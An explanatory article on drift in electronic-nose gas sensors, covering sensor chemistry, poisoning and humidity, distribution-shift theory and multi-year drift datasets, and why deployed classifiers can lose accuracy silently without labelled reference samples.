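# Sensor drift in electronic noses and the silent decline of learned categories in deployed AI

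## How an electronic nose recognises smells and why its sensors drift

An electronic nose identifies smells with an array of gas sensors and a trained classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples which combinations of sensor readings correspond to which smells. Each sensor can respond to several substances, because the classifier uses the combined response of the whole array. Its output is a name, such as "ethanol" or "spoiled milk", or sometimes a concentration. The first publication on such a device appeared in 1982. Researchers have since tried electronic noses on food, human breath and industrial emissions, but *Physical Confounding Factors Affecting Gas Sensors Response* (Robbiani, Lotesoriere and colleagues, 2023) reports that everyday industrial use remains rare. The main exception is odour monitoring around industrial plants in Europe, where operating permits sometimes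 require an electronic nose. The paper lists poor sensor stability among the obstacles to wider use, since the sensors' responses change over months while the classifier stays the same.

Developers also train AI models that recognise images or estimate medical risks once, then apply the learned categories to inputs that may change. Chemists have studied this problem in electronic noses for decades, and the hardware is simple enough that they can often trace a change in the readings to a physical cause.

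### From gas to resistance

Robbiani and colleagues compare the parts of an electronic nose with those of a mammal's sense of smell. The sampling system that draws in air corresponds to the nose, the sensors to the olfactory cells, the electronics that collect their signals to the olfactory bulb, and the classifier to the brain. An electronic nose matches a mixture as a whole against patterns from its training, whereas a laboratory gas analyser separates the mixture and identifies its compounds one by one.

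Most electronic noses use metal-oxide sensors, which are cheap and respond to many families of compounds. The working part is a film of oxide, usually tin dioxide, lying across two electrodes above a small heater. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation in Metal Oxide Semiconductor* (2026), the film typically operates between 200 °C and 500 °C. At that temperature, oxygen from the air settles on the oxide grains and captures electrons from their outer layers. Current then passes less easily from grain to grain, and the film's resistance rises. The steady resistance in clean air is the baseline.

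A reducing gas, one that readily reacts with oxygen, reverses this. Ethanol, acetone, ammonia and carbon monoxide all belong to the group. Their molecules react with the oxygen on the surface, the captured electrons return to the film, and the resistance falls. *Study of the response behavior of a CdS–SnO2 thick film* gives the reaction for propanol, an alcohol:

C₃H₇OH + 9 O⁻ → 3 CO₂ + 4 H₂O + 9 e⁻

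One molecule of propanol thus frees nine electrons. An oxidising gas such as nitrogen dioxide has the opposite effect and raises the resistance. (In some oxides, e.g. copper oxide, positive charges carry the current and both directions are reversed.)

This textbook account goes back to the 1950s, and chemists still dispute it. *Chemistry of Oxygen Ionosorption on SnO2 Surfaces* treats the mechanism as indispensable but concedes that little is known about which form of oxygen is responsible. In *Direct in situ spectroscopic evidence of the crucial role played by surface oxygen vacancies*, Kucharski, Ferrer and colleagues (2022) measured the surface composition and resistance of a working tin-dioxide sensor at the same time. They concluded that oxygen on the surface is only an intermediate stage on its way into the crystal. In their view, the resistance depends on vacancies, places near the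 surface where an oxygen atom is missing and has left electrons behind. Filling these vacancies raises the resistance. In a later experiment with nitrogen dioxide at room temperature, reported in *Spectroscopic Insight into the Role of Surface Oxygen Vacancies in the Detection of NO₂*, Kucharski, Vorochta and colleagues (2025) saw the ratio of oxygen to tin at the surface rise from 1.23 to 1.39 while the resistance rose from 1.5 to 320 kilohms. Both accounts predict that more oxygen means more resistance, so resistance measurements alone cannot show which is correct. But the researchers point out that the older model does not explain why a baseline drifts.

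A laboratory measurement usually has three phases: clean air flows over the sensors to set a baseline, the sample follows, and clean air then flushes the chamber until the sensors recover. In *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025) allowed 20 minutes for each cycle. They then computed several features, which are numbers that summarise the response. One is the relative difference, which is the change in resistance from clean air to the sample, divided by the resistance in clean air. A robot that carries its sensors through open air doesn't get these separate phases, because gusts change the concentration faster than the sensors can settle.

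### Why a pattern identifies what a single sensor cannot

Any gas that reacts with surface oxygen changes a metal-oxide sensor's resistance, so the sensor responds to a great many gases, a property chemists call cross-sensitivity. *Data-centric artificial olfactory system based on the eigengraph* describes an extreme case in which a bare tin-dioxide sensor gave mostly similar responses, between 70 and 80 per cent, to 10 parts per million of each of six gases, among them ethanol, acetone, ammonia and hydrogen sulphide. Such a sensor can detect a gas but can hardly identify it. A coating of copper oxide and gold multiplied the response to ethanol by about 27 and the response to ammonia by about 37. Other coatings favoured other gases.

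An invented example with two sensors, A and B, shows how these differences make it possible to identify a gas. A fixed amount of ethanol gives a reading of 4 on sensor A and 2 on sensor B, written (4, 2). The same amount of acetone gives (2, 4). A reading of 4 on sensor A alone is not enough to identify the gas, because it could come from ethanol or, if readings grow in proportion to the amount of gas, from twice as much acetone. Both readings together are enough, because twice as much acetone gives (4, 8) rather than (4, 2). A very simple classifier works here. It outputs ethanol if A's reading is larger and acetone if B's is larger.

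On a graph with A on one axis and B on the other, every sample is a point and the rule is the diagonal line where the two readings are equal. A slightly noisy ethanol sample at (3.6, 2.3) falls on the correct side. So does a strong one at (8, 4), because the rule depends on the ratio of the readings, not their size. The rule has only two possible outputs, so it classifies a third gas at (5, 1) as ethanol, along with a barely detectable trace at (0.2, 0.1), unless the designer adds a threshold or an "unknown" category.

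Real sensors overlap less neatly than this. In *Low-Power Detection of Food Preservatives by a Novel Nanowire-Based Sensor Array*, tin-oxide devices could detect ethanol from about 5 parts per million but acetone only from about 15, and individual devices of the same material varied. Adding more sensors helps only if they differ in kind. Itoh, Akamatsu and colleagues (2017), in *Selective Detection of Target Volatile Organic Compounds in Contaminated Humid Air*, found that six sensors of one type were not enough to pick out their target gases in humid air, and got better results after adding two sensors that work on a different principle. A designer can also run one sensor at several temperatures. The instrument in *Nanosensor Based on Thermal Gradient and Machine Learning* uses readings at five temperatures as the five coordinates of a single point, which lets it distinguish methanol from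 ethanol.

With five coordinates, or sixty, nobody can draw the boundary by eye, so a training procedure places it to put as many reference samples of known identity as possible on the correct side. A chemist can recalibrate a pH electrode with a few standard solutions, but an array needs many reference samples to cover the gases, mixtures and concentrations it will measure. This makes the instrument expensive to set up and recalibrate. Rudnitskaya (2018), in *Calibration Update and Drift Correction for Electronic Noses and Tongues*, calls frequent recalibration prohibitively costly. Operators therefore tend to keep using an old boundary for a long time.

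### What changes in the sensor, and how fast

Sensor drift is a change over time in a sensor's response to the same sample under the same nominal conditions. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2022) write in *Stability of Metal Oxide Semiconductor Gas Sensors* that a commercial sensor should give a stable signal for at least two to three years (17,000 to 26,000 hours). They add that no international index of stability exists and that manufacturers often keep their long-term data private.

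The heat that the sensor needs to work also degrades it. The oxide grains are usually smaller than 100 nanometres, and at operating temperature small grains merge into larger ones. This leaves the film with less surface for gas to react on and changes the contacts between grains. As a result, both the baseline and the response to gas drift over months and years, mostly in one direction.

Grain growth cannot be the whole explanation, though. *Origin of Baseline Drift in Metal Oxide Gas Sensors* (Müller and Sberveglieri, 2022) describes tests on tin-dioxide nanowires that were almost perfect single crystals, with few grains to merge. Kept at 400 °C in humid air, they still drifted, much as granular films do. Müller and Sberveglieri trace this to oxygen vacancies. The crystal contains many vacancies at the very high temperature used in manufacture, and cooling traps them. During use, oxygen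 slowly diffuses back in and fills them, which makes the film less conductive. The time this takes grows with the square of the crystal's size and falls steeply with temperature. They estimate that at 400 °C the crystal needs about 400 days of continuous operation to settle. Until then, in their model, conductivity falls as a power of the sensor's age. With the values they use, the exponent is roughly −0.36, so conductivity drops to a little under half with each tenfold increase in age, and drift would be fastest in a new sensor. The 400-day estimate relies on one kind of nanowire and borrowed diffusion data, so it is an order-of-magnitude figure, too rough to set a service interval.

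Long heating can also rearrange the sensor's crystal structure, and the sensor may then lose its selectivity for a gas as well as some of its sensitivity. One crystal form of tungsten oxide, the epsilon phase, attracts acetone strongly. *Selectivity in Chemiresistive Gas Sensors* cites an epsilon-phase film whose resistance fell about sevenfold in 0.9 parts per million of acetone and less than twofold in several other gases. But this phase is metastable, meaning that it can turn into a more stable form, and the film's selectivity for acetone depends on the phase surviving. Manufacturers add iron, silicon or chromium to stabilise it.

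Sensor poisoning depends on exposure rather than age, so a sensor in clean air may escape it for years, while one beside a freshly sealed window may be poisoned sooner. Chai and colleagues call a foreign gas a disturbance if it reacts reversibly with the sensor's surface, and a poison if it reacts irreversibly. The most common poisons are sulphur compounds and the silicone vapours that sealants and lubricants give off. They occupy the sites where the target gas would react, or disable the platinum and palladium particles that many films contain as catalysts. According to the 2026 review of drift compensation, poisoning is usually the main cause of long-term sensitivity loss in industrial settings.

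Changes in humidity affect the sensors' readings within hours and also over the seasons. Water molecules compete with those of the target gas for places on the sensor's surface and far outnumber them. Chai and colleagues report that at 38 °C, a relative humidity of 20 to 80 per cent corresponds to 14,000 to 56,000 parts per million of water, compared with tens of parts per million or less of the target gas. Robbiani and colleagues warn that even a difference in moisture between the clean air and the sample can produce a response when no odour is present. Temperature changes matter less in metal-oxide sensors because the heater keeps the film at a steady temperature, but large swings in the surrounding temperature still affect the readings, and the heater and its contacts also age.

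Wörner and colleagues sort these causes into two groups. First-order drift is a change in the sensor itself, through ageing or poisoning. Second-order drift comes from uncontrolled changes in the conditions of measurement, such as temperature and humidity. Some researchers would not count the second group as drift, since they define drift as a change under constant conditions. But conditions that are "nominally" constant, as in the definition above, can still vary. Wörner and colleagues sealed their instrument off from the room and fed it humidified air from a cylinder, yet over the year the relative humidity in the sensor chamber ranged from 69.5 to 81.7 per cent and the temperature from about 38 °C to 43 °C. An operator can record most second-order causes with a cheap hygrometer and thermometer. Huerta, Mosqueiro and colleagues (2016) used such readings to model how humidity and temperature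 affected an electronic nose that ran in a home for 537 days. The instrument has no comparable gauge for how much of a film's surface a poison has covered.

A second distinction concerns the form the change takes. To a first approximation a sensor's reading is

reading = baseline + sensitivity × concentration

where sensitivity means how much the reading changes per unit of gas. Take a baseline of 10, a sensitivity of 2 and a concentration of 5, which give a reading of 20. If the baseline shifts to 13, the reading in clean air becomes 13 and the reading in the sample 23; the gas still adds 10, and subtracting the new baseline puts the matter right. If instead the sensitivity falls to 1, clean air still reads 10 and the sample reads 15. A test with clean air exposes the first change and cannot expose the second, for which the operator needs a known amount of gas.

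Drift often affects both the baseline and the response. Humidity, for example, shifts the baseline and shrinks the response. In the nanowire tests that Müller and Sberveglieri describe, conductance in clean air and in carbon monoxide fell together, while the relative change on exposure stayed roughly constant, so a feature like the relative difference would cancel most of that drift. It would not correct for a poison that weakens the response but leaves the baseline unchanged. The sensors in an array also seldom change at the same rate. If all of them weakened in the same proportion, the result would look like a lower concentration of the same gas. When they weaken unequally, they change the pattern that the classifier uses to identify the gas.

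### Categories, distribution shift and silent failure

The graph paper in the two-sensor example represents an input space, which is the set of all possible inputs, with one axis for each number the classifier receives. A learned perceptual category is a named region of that space. In the example, "ethanol" is the half of the sheet where A exceeds B. For an array of 62 sensors like the one Wörner and colleagues used, with one number from each sensor, it is a region in 62 dimensions. An image model works the same way with far more axes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels amounts to 150,528 numbers, and "dog" is the region, with a very complicated shape, that the model assigns to dogs. The name comes from the people who labelled the training examples. The classifier receives only the numbers, and whether a point in the "ethanol" region really comes from ethanol depends on the sensors, the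 air and everything else between the substance and the reading.

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Sensor drift is one source, and Rudnitskaya names two others for sensor arrays, which are replacing a sensor and changes in the composition of the samples. Image models rarely have a problem like a poisoned sensor film, but their data may shift when a hospital buys a new scanner or when a model trained on summer photographs is used in winter. In all these cases, the data points move while the category boundaries the model learned stay fixed.

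Some of the resulting errors are easy to notice. A broken electrode gives a resistance that no gas could produce, and a technician replaces the part. A silent failure, by contrast, is a loss of accuracy that does not show in the system's outputs, confidence or error messages. *Miniaturized Electronic Noses for Food Quality and Safety* describes how one could arise in an instrument that monitors a cooking oil as it ages over weeks or months. A change in the signal may mean that the oil is turning rancid or that the sensor has drifted, and in both cases the instrument gives a normal-looking reading and identifies the smell as usual.

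In both electronic noses and deployed AI, inputs can shift while the learned boundaries stay fixed. The practical question is therefore which of the resulting losses of accuracy are detectable from the system's own output, and which can be found only by testing the system on a sample whose identity is already known.

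## Theory: why a drifting classifier can fail without any sign

### A poisoned sensor and a more confident classifier

In the two-sensor example, ethanol gives a reading of (4, 2) and acetone (2, 4), and the classifier outputs ethanol if sensor A reads higher than sensor B. Suppose silicone vapour poisons sensor A, which loses 80 per cent of its sensitivity to both gases, while clean air still reads (0, 0). The same ethanol sample now gives (0.8, 2), and the classifier calls it acetone. Acetone gives (0.4, 4) and is still classified correctly. If the two gases are equally common, accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent.

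Many classifiers report a confidence with each answer, which tends to grow with the distance between the reading and the boundary. Here the gap between the two readings can stand in for it. Before the poisoning the gap was 2 for both gases. Afterwards it is 1.2 for ethanol and 3.6 for acetone, so the mean has risen from 2.0 to 2.4 while half the answers have become wrong. The intermediate stages are just as misleading:

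| Sensitivity lost by A | Ethanol reads | Acetone reads | Accuracy | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (4, 2) | (2, 4) | 100% | 2.0 |
| 40% | (2.4, 2) | (1.2, 4) | 100% | 1.6 |
| 60% | (1.6, 2) | (0.8, 4) | 50% | 1.8 |
| 80% | (0.8, 2) | (0.4, 4) | 50% | 2.4 |

The mean gap shrinks while the classifier is still right. It reaches its lowest value, 1.5, when A has lost half its sensitivity and ethanol lies on the boundary. It grows again once ethanol has crossed. When A has lost two-thirds of its sensitivity, the mean gap is back at 2.0, so an operator who compared it with its value at installation would find no difference.

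Other signs remain. The instrument now outputs only acetone, and A's average reading has dropped from 3 to 0.6. But a working instrument would also output only acetone if the ethanol had gone, so the operator can't attribute the change in outputs to the sensor without knowing something about the air.

### What clean air reveals and what takes a known gas

The formula for a sensor's reading, in symbols, is

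r = b + g·c

where b is the baseline, g the sensitivity and c the concentration. A blank such as clean air has c = 0 and gives b alone. With a sample of known concentration c*, which gives the reading r*, the operator can then solve for g:

g = (r* − b) / c*

One unit is the usual amount of ethanol. Sensor A reads 0 in clean air both before and after the poisoning, but the known sample gives g = 4 before and g = 0.8 after. The operator needs both the clean-air and known-sample measurements, because a sample reading of 0.8 on its own would also fit an undamaged sensor whose baseline had fallen to −3.2.

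Each pair of sensor and gas in an array has its own g. A test with ethanol determines A's sensitivity to acetone only if the poison weakens both responses by the same factor. If the sensor has also lost selectivity, the operator needs a known sample of each gas.

The US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) distinguishes zero drift, the change in a monitor's output at zero pollutant, from calibration drift, the change at a known higher concentration. The check for calibration drift depends on how accurately the gas's concentration is known. *Sources of Bias in the Gas Analyzer* (2015), a chapter from the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes audit gases that laboratories can trace to standard reference materials.

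Much published work on drift addresses only b. *Lightweight Self-Detection and Self-Calibration Strategy for MEMS Gas Sensor Arrays* proposes a baseline that the instrument updates continually and subtracts from every reading. This helps when humidity moves the baseline, but in the poisoned example the baseline is (0, 0), so subtracting it leaves the error unchanged. *Impact Analysis of Temperature and Humidity Conditions on Electrochemical Sensor Response* includes a two-month drift test in clean air, during which the nitrogen dioxide sensor's output stayed between −7.7 and 14.8 parts per billion. A sensor that had lost most of its sensitivity could have stayed within the same range.

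Sensors checked against one another can also agree and still all be wrong. Rajan, van Schaijk and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-free Calibration in Sensor Networks*, use the same straight-line model. They note that methods with no reference recover the sensitivities only up to a common scale factor and lose the baselines completely. They tested five carbon dioxide sensors side by side in an office for a working week. When they used the least accurate sensor as the reference, all five agreed, but with an average error of about 527 parts per million. At night the sensors read about 1,000 parts per million, but the true level was near 410. Using the average of the five as the reference cut the error to between 42 and 46 parts per million. Rajan and colleagues attribute this to the good sensors outnumbering the bad ones, a condition that fails if one vapour poisons the whole array.

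### Three ways in which data can change

Machine-learning researchers describe these changes in terms of an input x (here, the pair of readings) and a label y (here, the true gas). Training data contain both, but the deployed classifier receives only x.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, an instrument trained mainly on strong samples might start to receive weak ones. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, add the condition that every new input could also have occurred in training. Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but each label still produces the same distribution of inputs, p(x|y). For example, ethanol might become rarer while the sensors respond to each gas as before.

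In the remaining case, p(y|x) changes, so the same reading now comes from a different substance. A healthy instrument gives (1, 2) for half a unit of acetone. After the poisoning, a full unit of ethanol gives a reading close to that.

The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls a change in the inputs "virtual drift" and a change in p(y|x) "real drift". Chemists use "real drift" differently. In *A method of gas sensor drift compensation*, it means a change within the sensing film rather than in the rest of the measuring system. A poisoned sensor usually changes both the inputs and p(y|x), a combination that *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls "mixture drift". A monitor without labels can detect mixture drift because the inputs have moved, but it cannot detect real drift, in the survey's sense, when the inputs stay the same.

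If the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of any statistic that a monitor computes from them, whatever happens to the labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a test on risk models in two domains. The test changed the relation between inputs and outcomes but not the inputs themselves, and every label-free measure showed exactly zero change. The set-up guaranteed this result, so it confirms the mathematics but does not show how often real data behave this way.

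### One set of readings, two sets of labels

Even when the inputs shift, monitoring them may not reveal the cause. Suppose sensor A may have lost 75 per cent of its sensitivity, and every sample in a given week reads (1, 2). If A is healthy, the samples are half a unit of acetone and the classifier is right every time. If A is damaged, they are a full unit of ethanol and the classifier is wrong every time. The readings, outputs and confidence are identical in both cases, and clean air reads (0, 0) in both, so collecting more readings of the same kind doesn't help. One sample of known ethanol would distinguish the two cases, because it reads (4, 2) on a healthy instrument and (1, 2) on a damaged one.

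Garg and colleagues consider an arbitrary classifier and assume perfect knowledge of the labelled training distribution and the distribution of new inputs. They prove that the classifier's accuracy on the new data can be determined if and only if this knowledge, together with assumptions about the shift, leaves only one possible p(y|x) for the new data. Every method of estimating accuracy without labels therefore depends on some assumption about the shift, even if its designers don't state it.

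An invented milk sorter shows how much the assumption matters. Its single sensor reads high or low, and a high reading means "spoiled". In training, 10 per cent of the cartons are spoiled. Nine-tenths of the spoiled cartons read high and nine-tenths of the fresh ones read low, so accuracy is 90 per cent and the output is "spoiled" for 18 per cent of cartons. Some months later that figure is 50 per cent. At least three explanations fit:

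- Under label shift, half the cartons really are spoiled and the sensor works as before. Accuracy is still 90 per cent.
- Under covariate shift, each reading means what it meant in training. A high reading comes from spoiled milk half the time, and a low one from fresh milk about 99 per cent of the time. Accuracy is about 74 per cent.
- If the sensor has drifted and a tenth of the cartons are spoiled, as before, then at least 40 per cent of all cartons are fresh milk with the label "spoiled". Accuracy is at most 60 per cent.

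Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two overlapping bell curves, in which the same classifier has a different error on the same unlabelled data depending on whether covariate shift or label shift occurred.

An earlier result concerns repair rather than measurement. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked when an algorithm can learn a good classifier for new data from labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs. They considered three assumptions:

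- **Similar inputs:** wherever two candidate classifiers disagree, the old and the new inputs fall in about equal proportions.
- **A shared good classifier:** at least one candidate has a low error on both the old and the new data.
- **Unchanged labelling:** p(y|x) is the same for both, as under covariate shift.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a shared good classifier together suffice. Ben-David and colleagues proved that unchanged labelling cannot replace either condition. For any algorithm and any number of samples, they construct a case in which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more.

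The proof uses points on a line. The training inputs lie at odd multiples of a tiny step, and all carry the label 0. The new inputs lie at the even multiples. One possible rule labels all the even points 1, and another labels them all 0. Both rules agree with every training label, and p(y|x) is unchanged under either, because no point occurs in both sets of inputs. Whatever classifier the algorithm produces, its error rates on the new inputs under the two rules add up to 1, so at least one of those error rates is one-half or more.

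Labels that alternate at microscopic steps are artificial, and a worst-case theorem does not imply that failure is common. Accuracy estimators often do well on the shifts their designers test, although *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) reports that the estimators' errors grow with the model's own. In chemical sensors, however, the ambiguity can arise without artificial labels, because a poison that weakens one sensor more than another can move the readings of one gas to where those of another used to lie.

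Because of the same ambiguity, an attempt to correct for drift can make a classifier worse. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, consider two equally common classes whose readings centre on −2 and +2, with a boundary at 0 (the numbers here are illustrative). The average reading then rises from 0 to 1. If the sensor has drifted and every reading has moved up by 1, the boundary should move to 1. But the average would also rise to 1 if the sensor had not drifted and the upper class now made up 75 per cent of samples. The best boundary would then be slightly below 0, and moving it to 1 would cause more errors. Jhawar and Wang point out that the full distribution of readings differs between the two cases, so a monitor that records more than the average may be able to distinguish them.

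If the two cases are equally likely and produce identical evidence, any method of choosing between the repairs is wrong at least half the time. If the evidence differs, the minimum error rate is (1 − TV)/2, where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical evidence to 1 for evidence that always separates the cases. With a TV of 0.2, any method is still wrong at least 40 per cent of the time.

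### What assumptions and labels can restore

Under covariate shift or label shift, the operator can work out the classifier's accuracy on the new data by weighting the training examples to match that data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) extends this method to covariate shift where the training outcomes are also incomplete, as when a lender learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepts. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) extends it to populations in which only the label frequencies change within each group, so the classifier's recall (the share of true cases it finds) and false-alarm rate stay the same as in training.

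A poisoned sensor violates both assumptions. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues make an assumption closer to chemistry, that the label causes the input and the inputs for each label may shift and stretch. Readings shift when a sensor's baseline changes and stretch when its sensitivity changes. In the poisoned example, A's readings fell from 4 and 2 to 0.8 and 0.4, one-fifth of their original values. An operator who is certain that the same two gases are present in the same amounts can work out the 80 per cent loss without a reference sample. The operator can't do this for the week of readings at (1, 2), because they don't know which gas was present.

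Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even when very strong assumptions hold, the number of samples an algorithm needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. Most of these samples can be unlabelled, which makes them easier to obtain.

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) takes another approach, in which a learner examines unlabelled new inputs and then either rejects them or accepts them and outputs a classifier. If it accepts, the classifier's error must be low with high probability, and it must normally accept if the new inputs follow the training distribution. The paper gives efficient algorithms for several simple families of classifier, including those with flat boundaries like the diagonal in the nose example.

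The guarantee is strongest when one rule correctly labels both the old and the new data. Otherwise it weakens in proportion to λ, the smallest combined error that any single rule makes on the two sets. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. If weak acetone at (1, 2) was common in training and ethanol now gives the same reading, λ is large, and the operator cannot measure it without labels for the new data. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks and proves that this extension also needs an assumption about the new labels.

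*Certify or Refuse* (2026) considers a system that must answer at least a share β of inputs with an error rate of at most α. If the share of new inputs falling in a region with no training labels exceeds 1 − (1 − α)β, any valid procedure must refuse to certify the system, apart from a small permitted chance of error. For a system that must answer 80 per cent of inputs with at most 10 per cent of its answers wrong, the limit is 28 per cent.

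Labels from the new conditions remove the need for these assumptions, and Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) calculate how many are necessary in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They study classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of one, and they require the set to contain the true label often enough in every category. Even unlimited unlabelled inputs cannot guarantee this without making the sets needlessly large. For sets that contain the true label 90 per cent of the time in each category, with 95 per cent confidence, their procedure needs at least 57 labelled samples per category to give useful thresholds for all of ten categories, and 101 per category for a thousand. Halving the error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels.

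A monitor can also stay silent because a shift has done no harm. In *Conformal Blindness*, Szabadváry (2026) simulated a forecaster that predicts one number from another, where the expected output is half the input. A monitor tested whether each outcome was typical for its input. When both averages moved from 0 to 2, the monitor raised an overwhelming alarm. When the input's average moved to 20 and the output's to 10, it raised none, although the new data were far from the old. The relation between the two numbers had not changed, and the predictions remained valid and just as precise. A monitor that checked only the inputs would have raised an alarm over this harmless shift.

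### How far the comparison between noses and AI holds

These theorems involve only inputs, labels and classifiers, so they apply equally to gas readings and photographs. Electronic-nose researchers have adopted the same framework. *Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems* (2015) treats readings from before the drift as the source data and each later batch as a new target. *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (2026) traces how the field moved from periodic calibration and statistical correction towards this view. Gas sensing and image classification differ in what changes and in how an operator can check it.

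| | Electronic nose | Deployed AI model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned boundaries | Fixed after training | Usually fixed, because the weights are | Exact |
| Limits of unlabelled data | Accuracy needs labels or an assumption | The same | Exact |
| Measuring device | Ageing and poisoning change the reading for the same gas | A new camera or scanner changes the image of the same object | Close, but image changes rarely reduce to a baseline and a sensitivity |
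| Surroundings | New mixtures, humidity, background gases | New populations, places, seasons | Close |
| Meaning of the category | Ethanol stays ethanol | People may redefine the category | Breaks down for pure substances |
| Blank | Clean air measures the baseline | No general equivalent; a dark frame tests only the camera | Mostly breaks down |
| Reference sample | Audit gas traceable to a standard, as EPA describes | A labelled case, which may be late, disputed or impossible to obtain | Depends on the category |

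An electronic nose's surroundings also change, and *Using context to adapt to sensor drift* (2020) lists background chemicals among the sources of variation in its readings. But chemists can use the substance itself as a fixed reference. If they measure ethanol from a certified bottle with the same instrument every month, any difference in the readings comes from the instrument or the measurement conditions.

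An AI developer who reruns a stored set of test images checks the model but not the current camera. If the weights have not changed, the model gives the same answers as last year, apart from small computational differences, and the accuracy score stays the same. Feeding last year's recorded readings back into an electronic nose's classifier would miss a poisoned sensor for the same reason. To test the whole system, the developer has to photograph known objects with the current camera or obtain correct labels for recent cases.

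Recent labels are also needed to catch a change in what a category means, unless other information, such as a written change in the definition, reveals it. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) covers the case in which people revise a visual category while the images stay the same. If a revision is as likely as not, any rule that uses only the images will be wrong half the time about whether one has happened. Some electronic noses face this problem too, because categories such as "spoiled milk", unlike "ethanol", depend on a human standard.

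Some AI categories have no agreed reference sample to check labels against. Two careful moderators, for example, may disagree about whether a comment is abusive. A model's measured accuracy then depends on whose labels the developer uses, and it can change when the labellers change, even if the model and its inputs stay the same.

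## Laboratory records: the same sensors measured for months and years

### Sixteen sensors over three years

Some laboratories have measured drift directly by exposing the same sensors to known gases for months or years. Researchers still use a dataset from the University of California San Diego, which contains 13,910 measurements taken with 16 metal-oxide sensors over 36 months. Vergara, Vembu and colleagues (2012) reported in *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles* that the sensors drifted and that classifiers lost accuracy as a result.

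*Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes an array with four copies each of four commercial sensor types in a sealed 60-millilitre chamber. Each measurement had the usual three phases: 50 seconds of dry air, 100 seconds of one gas diluted in dry air, and 200 seconds of dry air. The researchers injected six gases in random order: ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone, ethylene, ethanol and toluene. They computed eight features for each sensor, so each sample is a point in 128 dimensions. Seven of the eight features depend only on differences between readings, so adding a constant to the baseline would not change them. A baseline shift therefore cannot explain most of the lost accuracy in this record, and the sensors' sensitivity or speed of response must have changed too.

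The researchers divided the measurements into ten consecutive batches that differ greatly in size and composition. Ammonia makes up 43 per cent of batch 2 but only 7 per cent of batch 4, and batches 3 to 5 contain no toluene. Because the proportions of the gases change along with the sensors, either could cause a fall in accuracy from one batch to the next. An extended version of the dataset at the UCI Machine Learning Repository includes the concentration of every sample. *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings* (2026) uses this version to adjust each reading for the gas and its concentration before testing for drift.

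Warner, Devaraj and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Using context to make gas classifiers robust to sensor drift*, trained small neural networks on one batch at a time and tested them on every batch. Accuracy fell as the training and test batches got further apart. They then imitated an operator who keeps collecting labelled samples. For each batch from the third onwards, they trained new classifiers on all the earlier batches and tested them on that one. They left out toluene because some batches lacked it, which left five gases to classify.

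The table compares three of their classifiers. The support-vector ensemble is their version of Vergara and colleagues' method. It trains a separate classifier on each earlier batch and combines their votes, giving more weight to the classifiers that did best on the latest labelled batch. The plain network learns from all the earlier batches together. The context network also receives a sequence of labelled samples from those batches, so it can learn how the sensors have been changing.

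| Batch | Months | Samples without toluene | Support-vector ensemble | Plain network | Context network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11–13 | 1,586 | 69.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| 4 | 14–15 | 161 | 77.7% | 87.5% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 16 | 197 | 63.1% | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| 6 | 17–20 | 1,833 | 90.0% | 95.9% | 94.7% |
| 7 | 21 | 3,045 | 82.3% | 79.2% | 82.0% |
| 8 | 22–23 | 276 | 93.4% | 83.9% | 86.4% |
| 9 | 24, 30 | 369 | 79.4% | 89.6% | 93.9% |
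| 10 | 36 | 3,000 | 55.1% | 73.7% | 76.3% |
| Mean of batches | | | 76.4% | 86.9% | 88.2% |

All three classifiers do worst on batch 10, though accuracy does not fall steadily. No samples exist from the five months before that batch. Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, mention a deliberate five-month gap meant to let the sensors become contaminated. The ensemble is especially vulnerable to such a gap because its weights come from the previous batch and are only useful if the sensors have changed little since. Even so, these scores are better than an instrument that was never retrained could be expected to get, because the classifiers tested on batch 10 had been trained on labelled samples from as late as month 30.

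Context raised the average by little more than one percentage point over the plain network. Differences between implementations can be much larger. *Detecting Gas Vapor Leaks Using Uncalibrated Sensors* (2019) lists 87.8 per cent for the original support-vector ensemble on batch 3, while Warner and colleagues got 69.8 per cent with their own version. It also lists 98.6 per cent for a plain network trained on batches 1 and 2, compared with 88.1 per cent for Warner and colleagues. The latter's training data lacked toluene, but batches 1 and 2 contain only 79 samples of it. A lead of a point or two on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that one method handles drift better than another.

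The same record can also show whether a classifier's confidence falls along with its accuracy. Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, trained several common types of classifier on a random half of the data from the first ten months. On the other half, confidence was close to accuracy for all of them. Over the remaining 26 months, accuracy fell sharply for every type, but confidence clearly fell for only some.

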